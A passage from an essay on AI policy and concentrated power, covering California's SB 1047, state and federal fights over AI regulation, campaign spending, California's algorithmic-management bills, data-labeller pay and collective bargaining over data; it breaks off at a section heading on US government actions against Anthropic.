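A simple choice between open and closed AI is therefore unhelpful. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) reject that choice in the Wisconsin Law Review, pointing out that openness can let start-ups in and also help technology giants entrench themselves. Power would disperse more securely if developers in several countries kept releasing good models and users had more places to run them. The House chairmen want America to produce its own competitive open models. *AI and the Commons* (2024), a sympathetic reply to Widder and colleagues by the European think tank Open Future, calls for investment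 in public digital infrastructure.

Public money would help with compute, where openness helps least. It would have to pay for computers that the public owns, because most publicly funded programmes rent theirs from the large cloud companies, as Widder and colleagues note. Libertarians would object that a government that pays for the computers can decide who uses them and what those users release, and they could point to China's subsidies as a good example.

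## The fight over state AI laws

Congress never passed the licensing law that Altman asked for in 2023, so the states became the main place where American legislators tried to regulate frontier AI. In August 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, written by Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Since 2025 the two camps have mostly argued over preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject.

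### What SB 1047 required

The bill covered very few models. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model only if training it took more than 10²⁶ calculations (a one followed by 26 zeros) and the computing power cost more than $100 million. Someone who fine-tuned such a model took over responsibility for it only after spending more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the number of calculations, but only the legislature could change the dollar amounts, except for inflation adjustments. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated in June that the most advanced models at the time had used about a tenth of the compute needed to fall under the bill.

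Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety plan with any trade secrets removed. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as a biological weapon that killed large numbers of people or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage. The bill banned release if the risk was unreasonable. It also required yearly outside audits from 2026 and a report to the state's attorney general within 72 hours of a safety incident.

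Developers would not have needed a license to train or release a model, but they would have had to judge the risk themselves and answer for it in court. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum would be $10 million and then $30 million, on top of any damages. A court could compare a developer's safety plan with those of companies that had built similarly powerful models when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. That would have given the leading companies some influence over the standard, since a newcomer with a cheaper plan could look careless by comparison.

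Open weights were the hardest problem. The original developer stayed responsible for copies that other people had fine-tuned for less than $10 million, and the committee, which supported the bill, doubted that anyone could do this. OpenAI had said that its models' behaviour began to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens, or fragments of words. According to leaked figures, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. The bill set the same rules for open and closed developers, but it would have been much harder on the open ones because they cannot monitor or withdraw copies of their weights. The duty to shut a model down was less of a problem because the final text applied it only to copies that the developer still controlled.

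The June version of SB 1047 contained two measures aimed at concentrated power. The first was CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would let academics and start-ups do work they could not otherwise afford. The second required companies that sold access to covered models or large computing clusters to publish uniform prices, and banned them from discriminating unlawfully between customers. This resembled the utility-style rules that the Open Markets Institute wants for AI. By August the pricing rule was gone, and CalCompute had become a group that would write a plan, and only if the legislature later funded it. The safety bill that reached the governor would therefore have done little to disperse power. In the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), free-market and industry groups opposed to the bill complained that CalCompute was now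 "a mere feasibility study".

Legislators also weakened the regulator. Earlier drafts created a new state division to issue guidance and receive developers' certifications. Later amendments moved oversight and enforcement to the attorney general and left a nine-member board in place (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). The board had one seat for the open-source community and one for the AI industry, though no member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated.

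### Who supported SB 1047 and who opposed it

SB 1047's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth group Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. The first is mainly concerned with catastrophe, so the bill did not begin as an effort focused primarily on concentrated power. Unions joined later. The sponsors' statement, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), lists the service employees, the actors, the food and commercial workers, the ironworkers and the California Federation of Labor Unions.

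The supporters who talked about power mostly meant corporate power. Wiener called the veto a setback for "oversight of massive corporations". Accountable Tech, which had written *Zero Trust AI Governance* with the AI Now Institute a year earlier, organised a petition for the bill. Its director, Nicole Gill, said the veto entrenched a status quo that let "Big Tech monopolies" profit without regard for public safety.

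Researchers in the AI-ethics camp were less interested. The Assembly committee's June list of registered supporters and opponents included neither AI Now nor DAIR. Alex Hanna, DAIR's head of research, told CalMatters that SB 1047 showed that legislators were paying too much attention to existential risk and too little to discrimination. Hanna wanted them to consider banning facial recognition in criminal investigations instead. Samantha Gordon of the advocacy group TechEquity still saw "gaping holes" in California's rules but thought the passage of Wiener's bill was important progress.

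Another bill that year, Assembly Bill 2930, came closer to what Hanna wanted. It would have made discriminatory AI illegal in housing, lending, insurance and health care, with fines of $25,000 for each violation. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI lobbied against it, and so did nearly 100 companies from other industries, including Pfizer and Blue Shield of California. A Senate committee narrowed the bill to employment, and its sponsor withdrew it. The breadth of the opposition supports AI Now's 2025 point that many of the institutions with power over people through AI are not technology companies.

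On the libertarian side, a16z (2024) made the fullest case against SB 1047 in a letter to Wiener on 2 August. Jaikumar Ramaswamy, the firm's chief legal officer, wrote that the bill would "increase concentration in the AI technology market", because large software companies have "armies of lawyers" while start-ups have to hire expensive outside counsel. He also argued that the bill favoured closed models over open ones, and that its size thresholds would soon apply to start-ups.

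Some of this was right when Ramaswamy wrote it, but the August amendments addressed much of it. Unlike the final bill, the version he criticised required executives to certify risks under penalty of perjury, set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, and arguably required a shutdown switch for models outside the developer's control.

Ramaswamy's argument about thresholds was weaker. He wrote that early-stage start-ups routinely spent more than $100 million on training, but his evidence was that several had raised more than that from investors, not that they had spent it on one model. He counted three existing models above one of the bill's thresholds, but that threshold applied to fine-tuning a covered model, and the companies had trained all three from scratch. He was right that compute was growing quickly. At the rate he cited, 4.1 times a year, it grows tenfold in about 20 months. But the $100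 million minimum would still have exempted any developer that found a way to train a model for less.

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, though they would have had reason to support it if it had protected the largest companies from competition. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, also opposed it and signed the letter that described the bill as a threat to competition. Fortune (2024) reported in August that OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator all had registered lobbyists working on the bill. The American Prospect pointed out that both investors spoke for "little tech" while owning stakes in OpenAI. The bill exempted small firms, so the large companies' opposition is roughly what one would expect.

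Anthropic is a partial exception. It proposed amendments, Wiener accepted several, and the company then wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". A libertarian could describe this as a leading company helping to write rules for its own market, but the changes made the bill less burdensome for everyone it covered, which makes it less likely that they were meant to keep rivals out.

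Some people who might be expected to take the libertarian side took the other side. In their statement, the sponsors say that Vitalik Buterin and Elon Musk praised the bill, and they offer journalists an interview with Lawrence Lessig, who founded Creative Commons to make creative work easier to share. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told the Assembly committee that it would support the bill if legislators amended it.

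### The veto

Newsom (2024) gave reasons that neither camp had put first, and he did not mention concentrated power. He wrote that the bill could give the public a false sense of security by regulating only the largest models, because smaller, more specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or for important decisions. Hanna could have agreed with the second objection. The first should have worried Andreessen Horowitz, because a law without the size threshold would have reached the start-ups the firm wanted to protect.

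He also wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted" if Congress failed to act. He rejected this bill but left the state free to pass another.

Lobbying may have influenced the result. Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist close to Newsom, who had attended Kinney's birthday party. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked for a veto, and The American Prospect calculated that three of them had received more than $2.7 million from leading AI companies and investors over their careers. The total includes gifts from employees, and all three represent parts of Silicon Valley, so much of this money would probably have reached them anyway. Still, the bill had passed both houses by large margins and failed because Newsom vetoed it, and the industry had concentrated its efforts on him.

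A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and protects whistleblowers. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, developers have 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat. The law brought back the CalCompute planning group but left out SB 1047's ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risks. Advocates had also lowered their expectations. StateScoop reported that the groups urging Newsom to sign the bill asked for "basic transparency measures".

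### The federal attempts to stop the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, objected. The Senate softened the ban into a condition for receiving certain federal broadband money, but on 1 July it voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, led the effort to strike it after abandoning a compromise that she thought would not protect children and musicians. Many conservatives distrust large technology companies, so the vote was not a victory for the AI-ethics camp alone.

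A second attempt in Congress failed that autumn. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. A president cannot repeal a state's law, so the order relied on lawsuits and the threat of funding cuts. It required the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. States with those laws could lose some of their broadband funding. Trump also asked David Sacks, his AI adviser, to help draft a federal law that would override state AI laws, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety.

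The order did not stop states from regulating AI. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and two more large states, New York and Illinois, have passed similar laws. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), New York will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, starting on 1 January 2027. They can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. The Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. SB 1047 would have required such audits from 2026.

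Meanwhile, the largest companies have tried to shape a federal law. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only if it persuaded a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Outside evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the bill would have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

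A year earlier, Sacks had accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture. The leaked bill partly supports him, because a leading company was drafting the rules for its own industry. But a company that wanted a cartel would have asked for a barrier to entry, and the bill did not require developers to hold a licence. The bill fits the AI-ethics camp's expectations better, since it would have replaced stricter state rules with lighter federal ones that a regulated company had written.

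### Fifty sets of rules or one

Andreessen Horowitz also applies its argument about lawyers to state laws. It argues that if every state writes its own AI law, a company with a large legal department can keep up and a start-up can't. Perault and McCune (2025), in *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, want to regulate harmful use of AI rather than the development of models. In principle, the firm would have Congress set policy for the national market and let states punish harmful conduct within their borders.

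The cost of complying with a patchwork of state laws depends on how much the laws differ. Suppose it costs $1 million to comply with the first state's law. If the other 49 are nearly identical and add $100,000 each, the total is $5.9 million, or about 30 percent of sales for a company that sells $20 million a year. If all fifty conflict and each costs $1 million, the total is $50 million, which would put that company out of business. The same $50 million would be 0.25 percent of sales for a company that sells $20 billion a year. The argument about start-ups is therefore correct for any set of conflicting laws that applies to them.

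The New York law does not cover a company with $20 million in sales, which is far below its $500 million threshold. The patchwork of state laws is a bigger problem for laws on the use of AI in hiring, lending or housing, which can reach thousands of ordinary businesses. These laws are closer to the rules Andreessen Horowitz says it prefers. The firm can answer that existing law already covers much of the harm, as Ramaswamy wrote of bioweapons and cyberattacks, and that a state can prosecute fraud without requiring new paperwork. That answer would make its position consistent, but it also means that "regulate use" may add very few new rules.

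AI Now and its allies reply that preemption stops the only governments that have been willing to restrain AI companies. Amba Kak told a House subcommittee in May 2025 that the states had acted because Congress had not, and that a ten-year halt to state regulation would leave the public with little to replace the protection it lost. The bills that Congress considered in 2025 support her argument, because they would have blocked state rules without putting comparable federal ones in their place.

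A compromise is possible in theory. A federal law can set a ceiling, which no state may exceed, or a floor, which lets states go further. The AI-ethics camp could accept a floor. Andreessen Horowitz would object that a floor leaves the patchwork of state laws in place, because the strictest states would still set their own rules.

The dispute is awkward for both camps. Libertarians who fear central government are asking it to overrule fifty state governments. Their best answer is that a federal law that mainly forbids regulation gives officials less to do, and that California's rules would in practice bind the whole country. Ramaswamy's letter complained that SB 1047 applied even to developers with no connection to California. He wrote it while Joe Biden was president, so the firm's dislike of state rules does not depend on having an ally in the White House.

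The answer works for a narrow law that only limits states. It is less convincing for the December 2025 order, in which the president used federal money to pressure elected state legislatures. Preemption is also hard to reconcile with effective accelerationism's own case for variety over central planning. On that view, fifty state experiments should be better than a single federal rule, which would also give lobbyists one target instead of fifty.

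Surveillance poses a difficulty for the AI-ethics camp, which objects to the software that immigration officers and police use but still wants government to have more power over AI. Its members answer that inspecting a company is different from watching the public, and that good rules restrain government as well. CalMatters describes two California bills from 2024 that restrained state agencies, one by making them assess the risks of generative AI and the other by setting standards for the AI services they buy. Hanna's proposed ban on facial recognition would have stopped the police from using it.

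SB 1047 blurred the distinction. It required cloud companies to identify any customer who used enough compute to train a covered model, to keep the customer's payment details and IP addresses, and to give records to the attorney general on request. Few people spend $100 million on computing, so the rule would have applied to hardly anyone at first. But it would have given the state a way to find out who was training large models, which is close to what Jeremy Howard had warned about.

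Neither camp favors federal or state government on principle. AI Now's leaders advised a federal agency in 2021, and Andreessen denounced federal officials in 2024. By 2025 the White House agreed with the libertarian camp, while several state governments were more open to the AI-ethics left.

### Discrimination rules and "woke AI"

Sacks also wanted to override the states because of how their laws could affect what models say. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, including unintentional discrimination. Sacks argued in 2025 that a developer could comply only by building diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) into its models. The December order contained the same idea, stating that Colorado's law might force models to produce false results.

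Colorado's law applied to the effects of AI systems, so a bank whose system approved 60 percent of applicants from one group and 40 percent from another might have had to show that the difference had a legitimate cause. Sacks worries that a cautious developer would train its model to even out such results, and that this training would also affect the model's answers about history or politics. That could happen with a general-purpose model, whose developer doesn't know which bank will use it. But the law covered decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing, not a chatbot's opinions, and American employers have had to justify unequal effects since the 1970s without being forced to lie.

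Trump had already signed an order on model outputs, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, in July 2025. It told federal agencies to buy only truth-seeking and ideologically neutral language models, and named DEI as an example of ideology to avoid. The order covered only government purchases and expressed caution about regulating models in the private market. A developer could in principle sell the government one version and everybody else another, but many would find it cheaper to change the model for all their customers, the same mechanism Sacks feared in Colorado.

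Both measures would therefore let officials influence what models produce. Colorado's legislature passed its law in public, and a company accused under it could defend itself in court. Under the federal order, officials who answer to the president decide whether a product is neutral enough to buy. Someone who fears state control of AI should be at least as concerned about the order, especially because "neutral" leaves so much to the officials' judgement.

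### Campaign money and the midterms

Andreessen and Horowitz wrote in 2024 that their firm's political work was "entirely focused on defending Little Tech". In August 2025 the firm helped start Leading the Future, a political committee that supports candidates who favour light, national AI rules. Its other main backer was Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, a large AI company. The committee said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections.

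Supporters of stronger safeguards started with much less money. Their largest known gift was $20 million from Anthropic, in February 2026, to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who share their position. The gift is evidence against the view that the industry was united in opposing regulation. But it also made the campaign to restrain AI companies heavily dependent on one of them, which should make the AI-ethics camp uneasy.

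In November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The industry's campaign groups did poorly, though, and the groups that favoured safety rules did well. Well over $100 million in industry spending was not enough to secure a friendly Congress. That doesn't prove that voters punished the spending, because a swing of that size would have defeated some industry-backed candidates whatever their views on AI.

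Money may matter more in the next stage, when companies lobby over the details of a bill and few voters are watching. The new Congress meets in January 2027. Transformer thinks strong AI legislation has become much more likely, but Trump would still have to sign it, and he would have good reason to demand preemption in return. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois cover only a handful of companies. A broad federal ban on state AI laws could also remove rules on how employers, landlords and insurers use AI. California's legislators have spent the past two years fighting over the rules for employers.

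## California's bill on automated bosses: power over workers

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, score or discipline workers. California's unions tried to restrict it with Senate Bill 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which Democratic state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in December 2024. The legislature passed the bill in September 2025, and Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later. In September 2026 he signed a narrower version, SB 947, which takes effect in July 2027. Unlike the frontier AI laws, these bills applied to nearly every employer in the state, including the state government.

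### What SB 7 required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Employment* (2025), covered software that used machine learning, statistics or data analysis to produce scores, classifications or recommendations that assisted or replaced human judgment. Employers had to tell workers in writing at least 30 days before introducing such a system, and describe the data it would use and any quotas it would set. They also had to tell job applicants. Employers could not use the software to infer traits such as race or disability, to profile or punish workers for exercising their legal rights, or to make decisions based mainly on customer ratings.

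Stricter rules applied to discipline, dismissal and "deactivation", which means closing the account of someone who works through an app. An employer could not rely on software alone for these decisions. If it relied mainly on software, a human reviewer had to examine the result along with any other relevant information, such as a supervisor's evaluations. The worker would get a written notice naming a person to contact, and could ask for a copy of their own data from the past 12 months. The penalty for a violation was $500, though a court could also award damages.

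The California Federation of Labor Unions and the Teamsters sponsored the bill, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 7* (2025), an analysis of the July draft. The California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition, which included the technology trade group TechNet, grocers, hospitals, car washes and county governments. They cited an estimate that the bill would cost California businesses more than $1 billion a year if even a fraction of employees appealed decisions or requested their data. That is roughly $55 for each of the state's about 18 million jobs. By September, legislators had removed workers' rights to appeal and to sue. The final bill still required employers to tell workers about a right to correct their data, but no other clause created that right.

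Newsom agreed that employers' use of such systems could harm workers, but he objected that the bill required notices for "even the most innocuous tools" and restricted customer ratings, which can help an employer reward good work. Mintz's *Newsom Nixes No Robo Bosses Act* (2025) adds that he thought forthcoming rules from the state's privacy agency would cover part of the problem. LegiScan's *CA SB7* records an Assembly vote of 45 to 17, nine votes short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

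McNerney's second bill dropped the advance notices and the rule on customer ratings, and later lost its protection for independent contractors. The June 2026 draft still covered them, and Uber and Lyft were among its registered opponents, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026). The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), covers employees. That probably leaves out most ride-hailing and delivery drivers, the workers managed most by software. Even so, no other American state bans employers from relying on software alone to discipline or dismiss people, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (2026).

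Newsom signed other workplace laws on the same day. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) lists limits on software that infers workers' emotions, a general ban on technological surveillance in workplace bathrooms, and a duty to disclose when AI substantially causes a mass layoff.

### One dismissal with and without the bill

Suppose a woman works at a call centre where software scores every call for length and tone. Her employer expects an average of at least 70 out of 100. In March her manager moves her to the complaints line, where calls are longer and angrier. By May her average has fallen to 58, and the software recommends dismissing her.

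Without the bill, the company can act on that recommendation without anyone reviewing it. Most American employment is "at will", so an employer can dismiss someone for any legal reason or none. The worker might hear only that her performance was poor. She could ask for her personnel file, and for some of her data if the company is large enough to fall under California's privacy law, but nobody would have to tell her that a score had decided the matter. If she suspected discrimination she could sue, though the company would hold most of the evidence.

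Under the final version of SB 7, she would have known about the scoring system before it affected her. A reviewer would have had to look at her score and any other relevant information, and might have noticed the change of job in March. She could also have requested her data and pointed out the drop herself. But the bill would not have stopped the company from dismissing her, even if the reviewer had decided that the score was misleading.

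SB 947 is stricter on that point, because an employer cannot use a score that the reviewer considers inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. If the case reaches court, the employer must show that it followed the rules or did not rely mainly on the software. But the reviewer can corroborate the decision with the same data that produced the score. The worker's calls really were long, so a hurried reviewer could confirm the score without asking why they were long.

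| | SB 7, July 2025 draft | SB 7, final version | SB 947, signed 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before the software is used | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human review | Reviewer investigates independently | Reviewer considers the score and other relevant information | Reviewer must corroborate, but may use the same data |
| Access to her data | Yes, with a right to correct it | A copy of the past 12 months | A description |
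| Appeal to someone not involved in the decision | Yes | No | No |
| Right to sue | Yes | No | No |
| Independent contractors covered | Yes | Yes | No |

The July 2025 draft would have helped her most. It would have given her 30 days to appeal to someone with the authority to overturn the decision, and the company would have had to give her job back if she won. The Chamber of Commerce argued that this undermined at-will employment, and that a small restaurant with one manager would have to hire an outsider to hear appeals. The restaurant example is a good reason to exempt small restaurants, but a weak one for denying an appeal to someone at a company with thousands of employees.

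### Why the AI-ethics camp calls this concentration

Employers have always known more about their business than their workers do. Algorithmic management widens the gap, because the company can record everything a call-centre worker does and compare her with thousands of others, while she sees neither the data nor the formula. It also removes an informal check on dismissals. A supervisor who dismisses fifty people has to hear their objections and may come to agree with some of them, whereas software can apply the same rule to all fifty without anyone hearing what they have to say.

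Workers usually respond to a powerful employer by organising, and some software is designed to detect that. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a product with a "Union Vulnerability Index", which uses surveys and personnel data to flag groups or locations where workers might unionise. This is the best example for the AI-ethics camp, because the employer is using AI to weaken the organising that might restrain it. SB 7 would have banned employers from using software to profile workers for exercising their rights. SB 947 bans them from using it to "predict and take adverse action". Read literally, that could allow an employer to make the prediction as long as it punishes nobody.

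One employer's power over its staff is not always power concentration in the strict sense, because workers may be able to leave, but it comes closer if many employers buy the same system. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, argues that a few providers could standardise how employers measure performance and decide on recruitment, promotion and dismissal. A worker with a poor score could then get the same decision from every employer that uses the system. The employer might not be able to explain the score, since the data, documentation and expertise may belong to different companies.

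So far this is more a risk than a description of the market. The workplace products that the committee names come mostly from specialised vendors, not from the companies at the centre of AI Now's 2025 report. Amazon is the exception, because it is a major cloud computing company that also manages a huge warehouse workforce. The unions accuse it of using algorithms to set a pace that made workers skip bathroom breaks. Government also has this kind of power as an employer, which should interest libertarians, and county governments were among the opponents of SB 7.

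### The people who label the data

Algorithmic management also affects the workers AI depends on. TechEquity, which supported SB 7, interviewed contract workers who label data, moderate content and train search algorithms. They said automated checks had rejected their work, denied them pay or set quotas from information they could not see.

Kotaro Hara and colleagues measured the pay for this kind of work in 2018. They recorded 2,676 people doing 3.8 million tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where companies pay for small jobs such as labelling images. They estimated median earnings at about $2 an hour, after counting the time workers spent looking for tasks and doing work that was never paid for. Only 4 percent earned more than the federal minimum wage of $7.25. The study predates ChatGPT, and specialists who write or check difficult answers for newer models can earn far more.

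Time magazine reported in January 2023 that Sama, OpenAI's contractor in Kenya, paid workers about $1.32 to $2 an hour after tax to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for ChatGPT. OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, so the workers took home 11 to 16 percent of the rate. Sama said the rate also had to cover buildings, benefits and managers. Workers told Time they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said the number was 70. Some workers described lasting psychological harm.

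When Sama ended the contracts early, some of the workers lost their jobs and others moved to projects that paid less. One said the work had been a way to provide for their families. Libertarians can fairly point out that a bad job may still be the best one available, and that losing it can make people worse off. But the episode also supports the AI-ethics left, because two companies decided when the work started, what it paid and when it stopped, and the workers could only accept or leave. SB 7 would not have helped people in Nairobi, but it would have covered contractors in California, whom SB 947 no longer mentions.

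### Changing jobs, and what AI does to employment

Libertarians reply that a worker who can leave is not dominated. If the call centre treats her badly, a competitor can hire her, or she can use cheap AI to do the bookkeeping, advertising and legal paperwork for a business of her own. Employers who dismiss good people over a bad score will lose them to employers who don't. Software may also be fairer than a supervisor who dislikes her.

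How much this protects her depends on how much she would lose by leaving. Suppose she earns $50,000 and could quickly find similar work for $49,000. Her employer can then make the job worse by only about $1,000 a year, in pay or in stress, before she does better by quitting. If her next job would pay 25 percent less, that margin rises to $12,500. A loss that large is realistic for some people. In a 1993 study of Pennsylvania, Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found that experienced workers who lost jobs at struggling firms earned about 25 percent less in the long run. They studied a region in industrial decline, so the loss would be smaller for a young worker in a busy city.

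Workers can leave an employer more easily when jobs are plentiful, so Marc Andreessen's argument about unemployment bears on how much power employers have over them. In "Why AI Will Save the World" he calls the fear of mass unemployment a version of the "lump of labour" fallacy, the belief that there is a fixed amount of work to do. He argues that AI lets companies produce more at lower cost, so prices fall, customers spend what they save on other things, and companies hire people to produce those. He also expects workers who use AI to become more productive, so that employers compete for them and wages rise. He notes that people had similar fears about outsourcing in the 2000s and robots in the 2010s, yet by late 2019 the world had more jobs, at higher wages, than ever before.

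The argument holds only if people remain better or cheaper than AI at enough of the new work. They did with earlier machines, which could each do only a few things. Andreessen answers that if machines replaced all existing labour, goods would become almost free and entrepreneurs would create new industries. He may be right, but almost-free goods would not give anyone a way to bargain with an employer, or with whoever owned the machines.

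Evidence from industrial robots, an older technology, is mixed. Marciniak's review cites research that found lost jobs and lower wages in the American areas most exposed to robots. Germany lost manufacturing jobs, but other work made up for them, and in Japan cheaper robots led companies to expand and employ more people. In 2025, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard compared Danish workers' use of AI chatbots with their official pay records and found almost no effect on earnings or hours. The same year, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied American payroll data and found a 13 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, but no similar fall among older workers in those occupations.

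None of this points to mass unemployment, so the evidence as of 2025 favored Andreessen on that question. But both chatbot studies measured the effects of AI systems much weaker than those of late 2026. The American result also weakens his camp's reply on power, because young people with little experience have the least bargaining power, and fewer openings make it harder for them to leave a job.

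Algorithmic management is already widespread. In a 2024 OECD survey of more than 6,000 firms in six countries, 90 percent of American firms used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. Most managers thought the tools improved their decisions, but about two-thirds had some concern, such as unclear accountability or logic they could not follow. Fully automatic decisions are less common. SB 947's supporters cite a 2025 ResumeBuilder survey in which 60 percent of managers used AI for important decisions about workers, and a fifth of those, or 12 percent of all managers surveyed, let it decide without human input. ResumeBuilder sells help with job applications, so this is weak evidence, but even a much lower share of managers would affect many workers.

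Individual errors are easier to document than how often they occur. One company put AI cameras in its delivery vans, and drivers lost bonuses because the cameras penalised them when other cars cut in front. A driver could resign over this, but an appeal would be less disruptive for everyone.

Small employers have a stronger complaint about SB 7 than about the frontier AI laws. SB 7 had no size threshold, so a café with five employees might have had to write notices about its scheduling software. Opponents pointed out that small businesses often have no lawyer or personnel department and may not know how a product they bought works. SB 947 addresses much of this, because an owner who personally decides whom to dismiss has to do little to comply. The Chamber of Commerce still opposed it, fearing compliance costs and penalties. The $500 penalty per violation matters more to the café than to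 a large company. A company with $20 billion in sales that unlawfully dismissed 1,000 people would face $500,000 in civil penalties, or 0.0025 percent of sales, before any damages.

The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) calls SB 947 and its companion laws the strongest in the country. A federal law that preempts state AI rules could cancel them. SB 947 does not apply where a union contract explicitly waives it and protects workers from algorithmic management in some other way. Unions could use this exemption to win the right of appeal that legislators removed, but only about 6 percent of American private-sector workers belong to a union.

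### Bargaining over information

In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) propose extending collective bargaining from labour to information. Journalists, researchers, artists and online communities would pool what they produce and appoint trusted organisations to negotiate with AI companies. The negotiations could cover payment, reporting, and limits on how a company uses the material.

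Vincent and colleagues start from an old problem in economics. Copying information costs almost nothing, so competition drives its price towards zero, however much it cost to produce. Copyright, secrecy and the difficulty of extracting useful insights have let producers keep some of its value. AI makes extraction easy, so the gains go to whoever has the most capital to act on those insights, which gives investors a reason to pool their money further. Vincent and colleagues call the extreme case a "capital singularity", in which one or a few actors control most wealth and information.

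Bargaining together might help newspapers. Suppose the archives of 1,000 local newspapers are worth $10 million to an AI company, but any single archive adds only $1,000 because the others contain much the same facts. A newspaper that negotiates alone can ask for no more than $1,000, so the 1,000 newspapers get at most $1 million in total. If they negotiate as a group, they can ask for up to $10 million, or $10,000 each.

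The proposal differs from both camps' usual remedies. Vincent and colleagues doubt that regulation alone would work, because AI companies have political influence and governments struggle to coordinate across borders. Like Widder and colleagues, they doubt that open models can disperse power on their own. They doubt the same of open data, because published information is most useful to those best able to exploit it. Under their plan, the organisations holding information would release it on conditions, and it would be neither public nor owned by a single company.

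Collective bargaining over data still needs help from the state. When independent sellers agree on a price, antitrust law may treat them as a cartel, so Vincent and colleagues ask regulators for a "safe harbour" for these groups. Andreessen could call that a government-approved cartel, and Vincent and colleagues concede in a footnote that collective action by labour could create unhealthy cartels. A union of newspapers bargaining with three or four AI companies seems less dangerous than leaving those companies unopposed, but an organisation that controlled most medical data, for example, would need checks too.

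Getting people to join may be harder than getting permission. If 100 of the 1,000 newspapers stay out and sell cheaply, the AI company might get most of what it needs from them. Companies have also already copied much of the public internet. Vincent and colleagues want information producers to block unlicensed training. They also want researchers to find better ways to measure what each source contributes to a model, because negotiating a fair price requires a rough idea of the value.

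Book authors have shown that acting together can work under the right conditions. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works, to settle a class action over pirated books. But the authors had copyright, and their leverage came from the piracy, because the judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use. The call-centre worker does not own the recordings of her calls, and a data labeller usually signs away any rights to the labels. For them, the proposal would have to begin with an ordinary union that included data in its contract.

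Vincent and colleagues expect the opposing parties in negotiations to include some governments. A government can pressure a reluctant supplier in ways an ordinary customer cannot, as one American AI company found in 2026.

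## The US government's two actions against Anthropic

The US government used national-security powers against Anthropic twice in 2026. In March the Pentagon excluded the company from military work as a "supply chain risk", after it refused to drop two limits on how the armed forces could use its AI. In June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using its two newest models, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Both actions test the libertarian prediction that the state would take control of AI. They also test the consistency of the people who made that prediction, because some of them defended the Pentagon.

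### The contract dispute

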